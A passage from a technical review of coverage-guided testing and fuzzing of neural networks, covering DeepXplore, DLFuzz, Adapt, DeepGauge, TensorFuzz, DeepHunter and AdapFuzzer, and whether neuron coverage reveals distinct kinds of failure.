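A step size of 0.5 darkens pixel 1 by 0.05 and brightens pixel 2 by 0.35. A's confidence rises to 0.865, B's falls to 0.53 and the neuron's output rises to 0.195. Both networks still output "9", so the search takes another step of the same size. B's confidence drops to 0.44 and its output changes to "4", while A, now at 0.93, still outputs "9". The neuron's output reaches 0.29, which counts as covered, and DeepXplore saves the image.

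Without the neuron term, the gradient is $(-0.3,\ 0.4)$. Two steps along it also make B answer "4", with a confidence of 0.42 in "9", but the neuron reaches only 0.16 and stays unused.

### Allowed changes

Step 4 matters because an unrestricted gradient step produces speckled images that a camera would not produce. Pei and colleagues wrote three rules for images. The first changes the lighting by adding the same amount to every pixel or subtracting it, depending on the sign of the average gradient. The second confines the change to one small rectangle, as if something were blocking part of the lens. The third confines it to several tiny patches that can only get darker, like specks of dirt.

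Malware files need different rules because a changed file still has to work. The only change DeepXplore may make to an Android app is to add entries to its manifest, the file that lists the app's components and the permissions it requests. For PDFs, the search applies limits on how each feature can change, taken from earlier research on evading PDF malware detectors.

A rule can also prevent the search from reaching a failure. In the two-pixel example, the average of the gradient is positive, so the lighting rule brightens both pixels equally. Brightening them by 0.2 raises B's confidence in "9" from 0.62 to 0.66, and the search moves away from the failure it found without the rule.

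A shorter version of *DeepXplore* in Communications of the ACM acknowledges that its rules cover only a few of the distortions that cameras meet in practice. Snow and rain are hard to include because their gradients are hard to compute. The article also notes that a local gradient search cannot show that a network is free of errors.

### Disagreement as the oracle

DeepXplore borrows differential testing from software engineering, where it has been used on programs such as compilers and PDF viewers. The method runs several programs built for the same job on the same input and treats a disagreement as a sign of a bug. Unlike a search for adversarial examples, differential testing allows changes that a person can see. If one steering network turns left on a darkened photograph of a road and the others turn right, at least one of them is probably wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a driving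 network correctly turned left on the original photograph but turned right on a slightly darker copy, which would have taken the car into a guardrail.

A disagreement doesn't identify the network at fault. With three networks, Pei and colleagues let the majority decide, assuming it is more often right. If all the networks make the same mistake, the test misses it. Pei and colleagues consider this unlikely, since developers usually build and train their networks independently. However, their three classifiers for digits all learned from the same 60,000 images, and networks that share training data may well share errors.

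The method also needs the networks to differ enough. Pei and colleagues compared LeNet-1 with slightly altered copies of itself and counted the steps to the first disagreement, averaged over 100 seeds. When the copy had one more or one fewer filter in each convolutional layer, the search took 69.6 steps, and with a difference of four filters it took 18.7. When the copy's training set differed by 100 images out of 60,000, it took 616.1 steps, and with a difference of one image it found no disagreement within 1,000 steps.

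Visible changes may also make an image an unfair test. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) checks for this with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct images like those in its training data, and counts an image as invalid if the autoencoder reconstructs it poorly. The paper reports that, on classifiers for MNIST and for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, an average of 42% of the tests from DeepXplore and two other white-box tools were invalid. Under the lighting rule, the share was 94% for one MNIST network and 63% for another, but below 1% for two more. Validity here depends on a neural network's reconstructions, so these figures measure how unusual the images are, and people might still read many of the invalid ones correctly.

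### Failures in fifteen networks

Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five datasets, drawing 2,000 random seeds from the test set for each run. The numbers in each row are in the same order.

| Dataset and task | Neurons in each network | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 52; 148; 268 | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| ImageNet, photographs | 14,888; 16,168; 94,059 | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
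| Udacity, steering a car | 1,560; 1,560; 844 | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
| Contagio and VirusTotal, malicious PDFs | 402; 602; 802 | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
| Drebin, malicious Android apps | 402; 102; 212 | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 |

The ImageNet networks failed on nearly every seed, and the Android detectors failed on every seed. In one case, the search added three manifest entries, including one for Bluetooth, to a malicious app, and the detector classified it as harmless.

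No count exceeds 2,000, as expected if each seed gives at most one failure. The table therefore mostly shows how often a seed led to a disagreement, not how many categories of failure were found. A malware detector has only two outputs, so the 2,000 failures of each Android network fall into at most two categories: harmless apps flagged as malicious and malicious apps classified as harmless.

With the same number of inputs, DeepXplore covered 34.4% more neurons on average than random test images and 33.2% more than adversarial examples. Pei and colleagues also added 100 of the failures it found to the training data of three LeNets, labelled them by majority vote, and trained for five more passes through the data. Accuracy improved by 1–3% more than it did with the same number of random or adversarial images.

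In a separate experiment, DeepXplore used the search to find corrupted training data. It trained one LeNet-5 on clean digits and another on a copy in which 30% of the 9s were labelled 1. It then generated images that the clean network classified as 9 and the other as 1. By looking for the training images most similar to these, it identified 95.6% of the mislabelled ones. This method requires a clean network for comparison.

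### The diversity test

The neuron term is meant to produce different failures instead of many copies of one. Pei and colleagues tested it by running DeepXplore from 2,000 MNIST seeds with the term switched off ($\lambda_2 = 0$) and on ($\lambda_2 = 1$). They ran the comparison three times, with an activation threshold of 0.25.

| Experiment | Average $L_1$ distance, off and on | Neuron coverage, off and on | Failures, off and on |
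|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237.9; 283.3 | 69.4%; 70.6% | 871; 776 |
| 2 | 194.6; 253.2 | 66.7%; 67.8% | 789; 680 |
| 3 | 170.8; 182.7 | 68.9%; 70.2% | 734; 658 |

The average distance rose by 19%, 30% and 7%. Coverage rose by little more than one percentage point each time, and the number of failures fell by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues conclude that the term clearly makes the failures more diverse.

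The $L_1$ distance is the sum of the sizes of all the pixel changes between a failure and its seed. It measures how far a failure is from its seed, not how much the failures differ from one another. In the two-pixel example, the search with the neuron term ends at a distance of 0.8 from the seed and the search without it at 0.7. By this measure the term has increased diversity, although both searches found a 9 that B labels as a 4. A search could find fewer wrong labels and still score higher.

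The lighting rule makes the result even harder to interpret as diversity. Apart from the sample pictures in the paper, all the image experiments used only this rule, so the search could only make a digit brighter or darker, and the neuron term could not affect which parts of the digit changed. A larger distance therefore mostly means a larger change in brightness.

Pei and colleagues interpret the smaller number of failures as a sign that the search wasted less effort on repeats. They are right to distrust a raw count, but they counted neither wrong labels nor underlying causes, so the drop of 10% to 14% could equally mean that the search found fewer kinds of failure. The weight on the neuron term was ten times as large here as in the main MNIST experiments, so the term probably had a smaller effect in those experiments.

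### One network instead of several

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, removed the need for a second network. They went back to very small changes and to the seed as the oracle, but without a human label: if the network changes its answer, at least one of the two answers is wrong. DLFuzz changes the image to increase

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i \;-\; c \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} n_i$$

Here $c$ is the network's confidence in the original class, the $c_i$ are its confidences in the $k$ next most likely classes, and the $n_i$ are the outputs of $m$ chosen neurons. By default, $k$ is 4 and $m$ is 10. This is like hot/cold with four hot classes, so the search moves toward the four most likely wrong classes together rather than one at a time.

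DLFuzz follows each gradient for three steps. If an altered image adds enough coverage and stays close to the original, DLFuzz adds it to a list of new starting points. The idea comes from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many slightly changed inputs and building on the ones that reach new code. A single photograph can therefore lead to many related failures, whereas DeepXplore moves on after the first.

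Guo and colleagues also tried four ways of choosing neurons: those activated often in earlier tests, those activated rarely, those with the largest weights, and those close to the threshold. All four raised coverage more than DeepXplore did and performed about equally well. The first did slightly better and became the default, even though the method is meant to reach unused neurons.

Guo and colleagues compared DLFuzz with DeepXplore on three MNIST and three ImageNet networks, using 20 images for each network. On average, DLFuzz found 338.59% more failures, with perturbations 89.82% smaller and neuron coverage 2.86% higher. The gain in failures ranged from 135% to 584.62%. On one digit classifier, DeepXplore found 20 failures from the 20 seeds and DLFuzz found 47, so at least 27 of DLFuzz's failures came from a seed that had already produced one. Guo and colleagues did not count the different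 wrong labels, and the extra failures may be near copies.

DeepXplore makes visible changes on purpose, so DLFuzz's smaller perturbations are not clearly an advantage either. DLFuzz needs small changes because its oracle fails if the image turns into something else. Guo and colleagues checked all 366 failures that DLFuzz generated and found no image whose identity had changed. However, *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* found that the autoencoder classed 36% to 46% of DLFuzz's images as invalid on three MNIST classifiers and fewer than 1% on a fourth. Both checks can be right, because a digit with faint noise remains readable but doesn't resemble the clean training images.

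*Test4Deep* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2019) made a similar change. It also works on a single network, looks for images that the network labels differently from the original, and tries to activate more of the inactive neurons. On nine networks and three datasets, it produced 4.59% more failures than DeepXplore on average, with 25.88% more neuron coverage and 19.57% more diversity. The modest gain in failures is consistent with the view that much of DLFuzz's larger lead comes from saving several failures per seed.

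### Learning which neurons to pursue

All of these tools choose neurons by a fixed rule. *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2020) found that no fixed rule did well everywhere. For example, among the older tools, DeepXplore's rule gave the highest neuron coverage on LeNet-4, but a version of DLFuzz gave the highest on LeNet-5. The paper's tool, Adapt, therefore learns its rule during the test.

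Adapt describes every neuron by 29 yes-or-no features. Seventeen of them are fixed, such as the neuron's depth in the network, the type of its layer and the size of its weights. The other twelve change as the test proceeds, and record whether the neuron has ever been active, how often compared with other neurons, and whether it was active when the network failed. A rule is a list $p$ of 29 numbers between −1 and 1, one for each feature, and it gives neuron $n$ the score

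$$\text{score}_p(n) = F(n) \cdot p$$

where $F(n)$ is the neuron's list of features, written as ones and zeros. The search takes the ten neurons with the highest scores, computes the gradient of their summed outputs and follows it for three steps. It keeps any image that covers something new and stays close to the seed.

Adapt starts with 100 random rules, runs a search with each and records which neurons each one covered. To select 50 parents, it first takes the smallest group of rules that together covered the most neurons, then fills the remaining places with the rules that covered the most individually. Lee and colleagues give an example with six rules and three places. Rule 1 covers neurons 1 to 4 and rule 6 covers neurons 5 and 6, so together they cover every neuron and take two places. Rule 1 also covers the most neurons individually, so it takes the third place too, which doubles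 its chance of becoming a parent.

To make a new rule, Adapt picks two parents, takes each of the 29 numbers from one or the other at random, and adds a little noise. After another 100 rules, it selects parents again from the 300 most recent results.

Lee and colleagues ran each method for ten minutes per image on 20 digits and for an hour per image on 10 ImageNet photographs. Unlike Pei and Guo, they counted label diversity directly, as the number of distinct pairs of a seed image and a wrong label. In each cell of the table, the first number comes from searches guided by neuron coverage and the second from searches guided by top-k coverage, which counts a neuron as covered only if it is among the most active in its layer on some input.

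| How the search chooses neurons | LeNet-4 | LeNet-5 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt | 73; 48 | 109; 91 | 265; 300 | 15; 38 |
| DLFuzz, three rules in rotation | 33; 20 | 45; 31 | 100; 65 | 11; 3 |
| At random | 38; 33 | 39; 36 | 56; 10 | 10; 5 |
| DeepXplore's rule, never activated | 26; 15 | 37; 23 | 25; 15 | 10; 6 |
| DLFuzz, best single rule | 3; 1 | 4; 2 | 9; 6 | 8; 3 |

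Adapt found more wrong labels than any other method in every column, but the comparison covers only the ways of choosing neurons, not the complete tools. All the methods shared a search loop that follows only hidden neurons and has no term favouring a wrong label. Lee and colleagues also ran DeepXplore's rule on a single network with labelled images, so they did not use its search for inputs on which networks disagree.

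Within those limits, the random row is evidence against the idea behind DeepXplore. Choosing neurons at random found more wrong labels than choosing unused ones on both LeNets, and on VGG-19 when neuron coverage guided the search. Choosing unused neurons found more only on the two ImageNet networks under top-k coverage, by 15 to 10 and 6 to 5.

The last row shows that the number of failures can be a misleading measure of their diversity. On VGG-19, under neuron coverage, DLFuzz's best single rule produced an average of 4,713 failures per photograph, nearly as many as Adapt's 5,301, but it found only 9 wrong labels across the ten photographs, while Adapt found 265. Lee and colleagues explain that this rule favours the most frequently activated neurons, which hardly change during a test, so the search keeps producing similar images.

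Even Adapt missed many of the possible wrong labels. Twenty digit images with nine wrong labels each make 180 pairs of image and wrong label. Adapt found 109 of these on LeNet-5 after generating about 35,600 images per digit. Ten ImageNet photographs make 9,990 pairs, and it found at most 300. A tester who wanted new labels could instead run one search for each wrong class, or nine per digit, but Lee and colleagues did not include such an attack in their comparison.

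The rules that Adapt learned also suggest why targeting unused neurons can work poorly. On three of the four networks, the best rules for raising neuron coverage favoured neurons in the last quarter of the layers. On VGG-19, which ends in fully connected layers, Adapt instead learned to avoid the last quarter, as well as neurons that had never been active, which are the ones DeepXplore's rule selects. Some of these neurons may be too hard to activate with small changes to an image. Pei and colleagues had the same difficulty with the fully connected layers of their image and driving networks, and left those layers out when they measured how long DeepXplore takes to reach full coverage.

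## Fuzzing guided by recorded activations

All the searches in the last two sections compute a gradient to decide how to change an image. A fuzzer can instead change the image at random, then use the resulting activations to decide whether the changed image is a good starting point for further changes. This takes only forward passes, so the tester needs to read activations but not compute gradients, which requires less access than DeepXplore or hot/cold.

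### The fuzzing loop

Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers, describe the loop that such tools share. With random changes, it runs as follows:

1. Choose a seed input from a pool. At the start, the pool holds ordinary images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Change the seed at random in a way that should preserve its label, such as a slight rotation. The result is a mutant.
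3. Run the network on the mutant and record the activations.
4. If the network gives the mutant a different label from the seed, report a failure.
5. If the activations count as new, add the mutant to the pool.
6. Return to step 1 until the time runs out.

Step 5 makes the loop different from plain random testing. One small rotation may not cause an error, but the fuzzer can later pick the rotated image again and blur it, then darken the result. Changes build up over many rounds, and the activations determine which mutants the fuzzer keeps changing.

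The loop therefore depends on what counts as new. Once the pool has activated most of the neurons that random changes can reach, almost nothing counts as new under basic neuron coverage, so the pool stops growing.

### Sections, boundaries and distances

*DeepGauge* (2018) proposes finer measures. The tester first runs the network on its training images and records the lowest and highest output of every neuron. The first measure, k-multisection neuron coverage, divides the range between these two values into $k$ equal sections and gives the share of all sections that the test inputs reach:

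$$\text{KMNCov}(T) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} \left|\{\,i : \exists\, x \in T,\ \text{out}(n,x) \in S_i^n\,\}\right|}{k\,|N|}$$

Here $S_i^n$ is section $i$ of neuron $n$, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the formula for neuron coverage.

Two further measures cover neuron outputs outside the training range. Neuron boundary coverage is the share of outside regions that the tests reach, with one region below the range and one above it for each neuron. Strong neuron activation coverage includes only the regions above the range. All three measures require the training data.

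TensorFuzz, a fuzzer by Odena and Goodfellow, doesn't divide the outputs into sections. As the survey by Guo and colleagues describes it, the tool treats the outputs of a layer as one point $a(x)$ in space and saves an input if that point is far enough from every point already saved:

$$\min_{s \in P} \left\|a(x) - a(s)\right\|_2 > d$$

$P$ is the set of saved inputs and $d$ is a distance the tester chooses. TensorFuzz uses an approximate nearest-neighbour search to find the closest saved point quickly, so it may occasionally return a point that is slightly farther away.

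In an invented example, a layer has two neurons, A and B. On the training images, A's output ranged from 0 to 8 and B's from 0 to 4. With $k = 4$, each section of A's range is 2 wide and each section of B's is 1 wide. The distance threshold $d$ is 2, and five test inputs arrive in order.

| Input | Output of A | Output of B | New under DeepGauge's measures | Distance to the nearest saved input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
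| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | First section of A, first of B | None saved yet |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | Third section of A, third of B | 4.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.6 | Region above A's range | 4.0 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 2.5 | Fourth section of A | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.9 | Nothing | 2.4 |

The five inputs reach three sections of A and two of B, so k-multisection coverage is 5/8, or 62.5%. They reach one of the four outside regions, so boundary coverage is 25%, and one of the two upper regions, so strong activation coverage is 50%. Basic neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 is already 100% after the first input. If A and B are ReLU neurons, their outputs can't fall below 0, so boundary coverage can't exceed 50% here.

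The two approaches treat inputs 4 and 5 differently. Input 4 hardly differs from input 2, but it moves A's output into a new section, so DeepGauge's measure counts it as new and TensorFuzz discards it. Input 5 combines a low output of A with a fairly high output of B, which no earlier input did. TensorFuzz saves it, but DeepGauge's measures don't count it as new because earlier inputs had already reached each neuron's section separately. TensorFuzz's choices depend heavily on the threshold $d$. With $d = 1$ it would save both inputs, and with $d = 3$ it would save neither.

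*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) also objects that sections and thresholds ignore how far one input's activations lie from another's. It proposes measuring how much an input's activations differ from those of the training images, because networks probably make more errors on unfamiliar inputs. Surprise coverage divides the range of these differences into equal buckets and counts the buckets that the tests reach. These buckets are again sections of a range, but each input has one number instead of one per neuron.

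### The range of current measures

The survey by Guo and colleagues lists 79 coverage measures and classifies 58 as grey-box, 11 as white-box and 10 as black-box. It uses these terms much as Casper and colleagues do.

Of the 79, 48 are for feedforward networks, which include all the image classifiers discussed so far. The survey groups these 48 by the part of the network they record.

| Part of the network | Number of measures | An example of what counts |
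|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 16 | Reaching a new section of a neuron's training range |
| One layer at a time | 13 | A new cluster of layer outputs, as in TensorFuzz |
| Paths through several layers | 17 | A new sequence of active and inactive neurons from layer to layer |
| Connections between neurons | 2 | A new pattern in the gradients of the last layer's weights |

About half of the 48 need training inputs. The survey's table lists TensorFuzz among them, but the procedure the survey describes only compares test inputs with one another.

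Some newer measures try to leave out neurons that have little effect on the answer. DeepImportance, for example, traces the network's decisions backwards to find the neurons that contribute most to them. For each of these neurons, it groups the outputs on the training data into clusters, then counts how many combinations of clusters the tests reach across the neurons. Another measure, NeuraL Coverage, computes how much each neuron in a layer varies over the test set and which neurons vary together, without using sections.

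The survey lists only one measure for transformers, the design behind most current language models. Like DeepGauge, this measure divides activation ranges into sections, but it does so for the network's representations of words and the attention weights between pairs of words. Most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers. Of the 89 papers, 64 used MNIST and 50 used a LeNet.

The survey also tabulates what researchers measured when testing tools that generate inputs. In 36 studies, they reported the number or proportion of generated inputs, usually those that caused errors. They assessed the diversity of the errors in only nine studies.

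### How DeepHunter changes an image

The experiments in *DeepGauge* used existing adversarial attacks to produce inputs that raised its new measures, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes. The paper included no new way to generate tests. In *DeepHunter* (2018), Xie, Ma and colleagues built a fuzzer that can use any of several coverage measures to choose which mutants to keep.

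DeepHunter can change an image in eight ways. Four change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise), and four move pixels (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating). Since several moves in a row can make an image unrecognizable, DeepHunter allows at most one move between an original image and any of its descendants.

It allows repeated changes to pixel values, within a limit. If $L_0$ is the number of pixels changed and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel, DeepHunter accepts a mutant when

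$$\begin{cases} L_\infty \le 255 & \text{if } L_0 < \alpha \times \text{number of pixels} \\ L_\infty < \beta \times 255 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A few pixels may therefore change by any amount, but if many change, each may change only a little. With $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, up to 15 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image may take any value. If more than 15 change, each must change by less than 51 grey levels.

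DeepHunter measures these changes from the original image rather than the latest mutant, so that many small changes can't add up to a large one. If it has rotated the image, it compares the mutant with the rotated original, because pixel distance overstates how much a rotation changes an image.

The rules depend on the assumption that any image within the limits keeps its label. This is reasonable for random changes but not guaranteed. Changing fifteen well-chosen pixels could close the top of some 4s and turn them into 9s, though random noise is unlikely to change exactly those pixels.

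### How DeepHunter chooses seeds

A network can process many images in one pass, so DeepHunter keeps its pool in batches. It chooses a batch according to how often it has used it before:

$$P(B) = \begin{cases} 1 - f(B)/\gamma & \text{if } f(B) < (1 - p_{\min})\,\gamma \\ p_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f(B)$ is the number of times DeepHunter has used batch $B$. If $\gamma$ is 20 and $p_{\min}$ is 0.1, the probability of selecting a batch is 1 when it is new, 0.5 after ten uses, and 0.1 after 18 or more.

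Within a batch, DeepHunter applies more mutations to images that still have room to change. It estimates this room as the largest total change that the limit $\beta$ permits across all pixels, minus the total change so far.

DeepHunter checks each mutant's label before it looks at coverage. If the label has changed, it records the mutant as a failure and keeps it out of the pool. Correctly classified mutants enter the pool only if their batch adds coverage. The coverage measure therefore makes the pool more varied but doesn't filter the failures. One image in the pool can produce many nearly identical failures, and DeepHunter reports them all.

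### What DeepHunter found

Xie and colleagues tested seven networks: three LeNets on MNIST, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, and MobileNet and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They ran DeepHunter for 24 hours with each of six coverage measures, starting from 1,000 correctly classified images for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 500 for ImageNet. One of these measures, bottom-k coverage, is the reverse of top-k coverage, counting neurons that have been among the least active in their layer. The table gives average coverage over all seven networks and separate failure totals for small and large networks.

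| Measure guiding the search | Average coverage, before and after | Failures in the three LeNets | Failures in the four larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 28.3%; 33.9% | 14,500 | 5,000 |
| k-multisection | 28.8%; 75.8% | 2,400 | 32,200 |
| Boundary | 0.4%; 10.8% | 12,700 | 36,300 |
| Strong activation | 0.2%; 12.3% | 14,600 | 34,800 |
| Top-k | 41.4%; 45.6% | 10,300 | 39,200 |
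| Bottom-k | 28.2%; 32.2% | 16,300 | 37,900 |

Neuron coverage was among the better guides on the LeNets but by far the worst on the larger networks. On ResNet-20, fuzzing guided by it found no failures. Xie and colleagues explain that after 24 batches no mutant raised neuron coverage, so the pool stopped growing. From then on, every mutant was one change away from an image already in the pool, and one change within DeepHunter's conservative limits on mutation rarely fooled the network. A finer measure would have kept more mutants in the pool and let changes accumulate.

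This suggests that a coverage measure can help simply by letting enough mutants into the pool, whether or not their activations are interesting. This effect can't be the whole explanation, because k-multisection coverage rose the most but led to the fewest failures on the LeNets.

Xie and colleagues describe the experiment as a search for diverse errors, but they count distinct images and don't report how many different wrong labels the failures include.

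They also used mutants to compare versions of a network from different stages of training. For the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, they kept two earlier versions and ran them on mutants that the final version had classified correctly. Under boundary coverage, the earliest versions classified 86.4% of these correctly on average, and the middle versions 91.5%. Under neuron coverage, the figures were much closer, at 94.2% and 95.7%. All versions had classified every starting image correctly, so these differences in quality appeared only on the mutants.

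### Choosing neglected seeds or recent ones

In *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Xie, Chen and colleagues compared ways of choosing seeds. Fuzzers for ordinary software often favour the seeds that most recently reached new code, on the assumption that similar inputs will reach neighbouring code. TensorFuzz has a similar rule, as does DeepTest, which tests self-driving networks with changes such as fog and rain.

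The researchers put both rules into DeepHunter and ran them on LeNet-4, starting from 500 correctly classified digits. Neuron coverage guided every run except the last. Each run lasted 2,000 rounds, or about eight minutes at the reported average of 0.24 seconds per round.

| How the fuzzer chose seeds | Failures found |
|---|---|
| Favouring seldom-used seeds (DeepHunter) | 2,096 |
| All seeds equally likely | 2,030 |
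| Favouring recent seeds (TensorFuzz's rule) | 680 |
| Favouring recent seeds (DeepTest's rule) | 677 |
| Random testing without coverage guidance | 390 |

Preferring seldom-used seeds, which Xie and colleagues present as a way to make mutants more diverse, found three times as many failures as either rule that favoured recent seeds. Choosing seeds with equal probability found almost as many, so most of the gain came from not concentrating on the newest seeds. The newest mutants may lead to fewer failures because they have often used up much of the change that DeepHunter's limits allow. The comparison is weak evidence about TensorFuzz as a whole, since it used only TensorFuzz's rule for choosing seeds and not its distance measure.

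The gap between guided and unguided testing is also hard to interpret. When seldom-used seeds were favoured, guided runs found more failures than the unguided run under all five coverage measures, from 1,124 with k-multisection coverage to 2,096 with neuron coverage. But the paper doesn't state whether the unguided run also saved mutants for later rounds. If it didn't, the guided runs had the advantage of combining several changes in one image, and a fuzzer that saved mutants at random might have done just as well.

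### Choosing seeds by how they look

Dan, Admodisastro and colleagues (2026), in *AdapFuzzer*, look for diversity in the images themselves, before the fuzzer has run any of them. Their method builds a queue of 100 seeds one at a time. For each place, it draws 20 candidates at random from the test images and adds the one that is furthest from its nearest neighbour in the queue:

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s \in S}\ \min_{l \in L}\ D(s, l)$$

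$S$ is the set of candidates, $L$ is the queue so far and $D$ is a distance between images. For example, if each image were a single number, the queue might hold 0 and 10, and the candidates might be 2, 6 and 11. The candidates' distances to the nearest queued image would then be 2, 4 and 1, so the method would add 6.

The distance comes from a separate neural network that turns an image into a list of features. Dan and colleagues trained two such networks, one sensitive to shape and one to texture. This is what the first section calls feature diversity, and measuring it requires no access to the network under test.

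In the experiments, this method replaced the random choice of seeds in four existing tools. The modified tools tested six networks: three LeNets, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. The table gives the average number of failures across the six networks.

| Tool | Random seeds | Seeds chosen by shape | Seeds chosen by texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 13.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 |
| DLFuzz | 11.4 | 14.2 | 16.6 |
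| TensorFuzz | 344.4 | 363.8 | 464.6 |
| DeepHunter | 79.2 | 85.0 | 90.7 |

Choosing seeds by texture increased the number of failures by 15% to 46%, depending on the tool. The paper's text claims much larger gains, with an average of 13 times as many failures as with random seeds and up to 200 times in the best case. But the largest gain in its table for any one tool and network is less than fivefold, for DLFuzz on LeNet-1, so the smaller figures are safer to rely on.

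With DeepHunter on LeNet-5, texture-based seeds lowered neuron coverage from 36.4% to 27.1%. Dan and colleagues suggest that handwritten digits have too little texture for the method to work well. But on LeNet-5 the same seeds raised coverage for the other three tools and raised DeepHunter's failure count from 66.4 to 89.1.

AdapFuzzer combines this selection with mutants made by a second network, which it trains to produce small perturbations that mislead the network under test while keeping the image realistic. These perturbations replace fixed changes such as blur. The training appears to require gradients from the network under test. If so, the complete tool needs as much access as the searches in the previous sections. AdapFuzzer also prioritizes seeds that have recently added coverage or caused new kinds of failure, and gradually lowers the priority of the rest.

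In a comparison with DeepXplore, TensorFuzz, DeepHunter and the fast gradient sign method, AdapFuzzer reached the highest neuron coverage on all six networks and found the most failures on five. On ResNet-50 it found 742.2 failures on average, and the next best method found 365.4. On VGG-16 it found the fewest despite the highest coverage, with 20.5 failures against at least 111.1 for each of the others. Dan and colleagues don't explain this result. They count failures but don't report which wrong labels the networks gave, so their experiments don't show whether more varied seeds lead to more failure categories.

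## Whether higher coverage finds more kinds of failure

Coverage can help a tester find varied failures only if inputs that activate different neurons also exercise different rules the network has learned. Pei and colleagues argue that they do, because each neuron tends to respond to its own feature of the input.

Pei and colleagues' main evidence is that, on LeNet-5, two images of the same digit shared an average of 74.2 active neurons, while images of two different digits shared 45.9. A second image of the same digit therefore adds about 10 neurons to coverage, while an image of another digit adds about 38. Coverage does respond to a change of digit, but a tester can already see which digits the test set contains. Pei and colleagues didn't compare different mistakes on the same digit.

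Code coverage also relies on the assumption that inputs which run the same lines tend to succeed or fail together, so one test can represent many. Aghababaeyan and colleagues point out that adversarial examples break this assumption. An image and its slightly altered copy may activate nearly the same neurons, even though the network classifies only one of them correctly.

### Ordinary errors and adversarial ones

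Researchers have mostly validated coverage measures by showing that coverage rises when a test set includes adversarial examples. Li and colleagues (2019) examined whether several structural coverage measures also track a network's errors on unaltered images. According to Aghababaeyan and colleagues, the study found no strong correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified images in an ordinary test set.

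Li and colleagues explain that adversarial examples are spread throughout the regions of activation that coverage measures count, but misclassified ordinary images are sparse, so reaching more regions does little to find them. Chen and colleagues reported a similar result, with a positive correlation only when the test set included adversarial examples. That correlation may arise only because adversarial examples produce unusual activations as well as errors, so adding them raises both coverage and the number of errors.

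Coverage has also been a poor guide to repairing networks. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong et al., 2019) found that retraining on inputs that improve coverage did not make networks more robust to adversarial attack.

Another objection is that maximising coverage does not separate the activations that matter to a decision from those that don't. Duan, Che and Yang (2026) argue this in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, citing *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* by Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). A search can then use much of its budget activating neurons that barely affect the answer.

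*Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still supports the comparison with code. It argues that running more of a program's statements makes finding a problem more likely, and that neuron activity should likewise show whether inputs have passed through all possible cases. Defenders of coverage can also reply that it is meant to guide changes to images, so a weak correlation on unaltered photographs is irrelevant. Guided runs did find more failures than the unguided run in the previous section's fuzzing experiments, but those experiments didn't measure how many kinds of failure were found.

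### Grouping errors into faults

Aghababaeyan and colleagues think that counting misclassified images was itself part of the problem. In preliminary experiments, they found no significant correlation between the error rate of a test set and either its coverage or its diversity, and they suspected that repeated errors were hiding any relationship. They therefore estimated the number of distinct faults in a network as follows:

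1. Run the trained network on its training and test images and collect every error.
2. Describe each misclassified image by 512 features from VGG-16, its true label and the label the network gave it.
3. Compress these 514 numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.
4. Group the results with HDBSCAN, which looks for dense clusters of any shape and leaves isolated items out as noise.

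They tried more than 500 settings for each network and chose among them using two standard scores for how compact and well separated the clusters were. They also inspected the feature patterns within clusters by eye.

Each of the six networks made between 2,880 and 11,296 errors, which formed between 85 and 187 clusters. The network with the fewest errors, a 12-layer classifier for CIFAR-10, had the most clusters. The researchers tuned the clustering separately for each network, so the totals aren't strictly comparable, but they show that a raw error count is a poor measure of variety.

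A failure category can include more than one of these faults. Ten digits allow 90 pairs of a true label and a wrong label, but LeNet-1 had 137 clusters on MNIST, so at least one pair must appear in more than one cluster. For example, a network might misclassify some 9s as 4s because of a closed loop at the top and others because of a slanted stem. Counting labels would put both kinds of error in one category, while the clustering could separate them.

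To check that clusters correspond to causes of failure, Aghababaeyan and colleagues retrained two CIFAR-10 networks on the original data plus 85% of one cluster, then tested them on the remaining 15%. They did this for each network's ten largest clusters. Each cluster contained only images that the original network had misclassified.

| Network | Accuracy on the rest of the same cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
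|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.64% | 27.74% |
| ResNet-20 | 69% | 29.80% |

Retraining helped most with the cluster it targeted, as expected if the images in a cluster fail for the same reason. However, training on some images would probably improve accuracy on similar images with the same correct label, regardless of what caused the errors. The researchers also don't report results from retraining on the original data alone, so the accuracy of nearly 30% on other clusters might come partly from the additional training.

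### Image diversity compared with coverage

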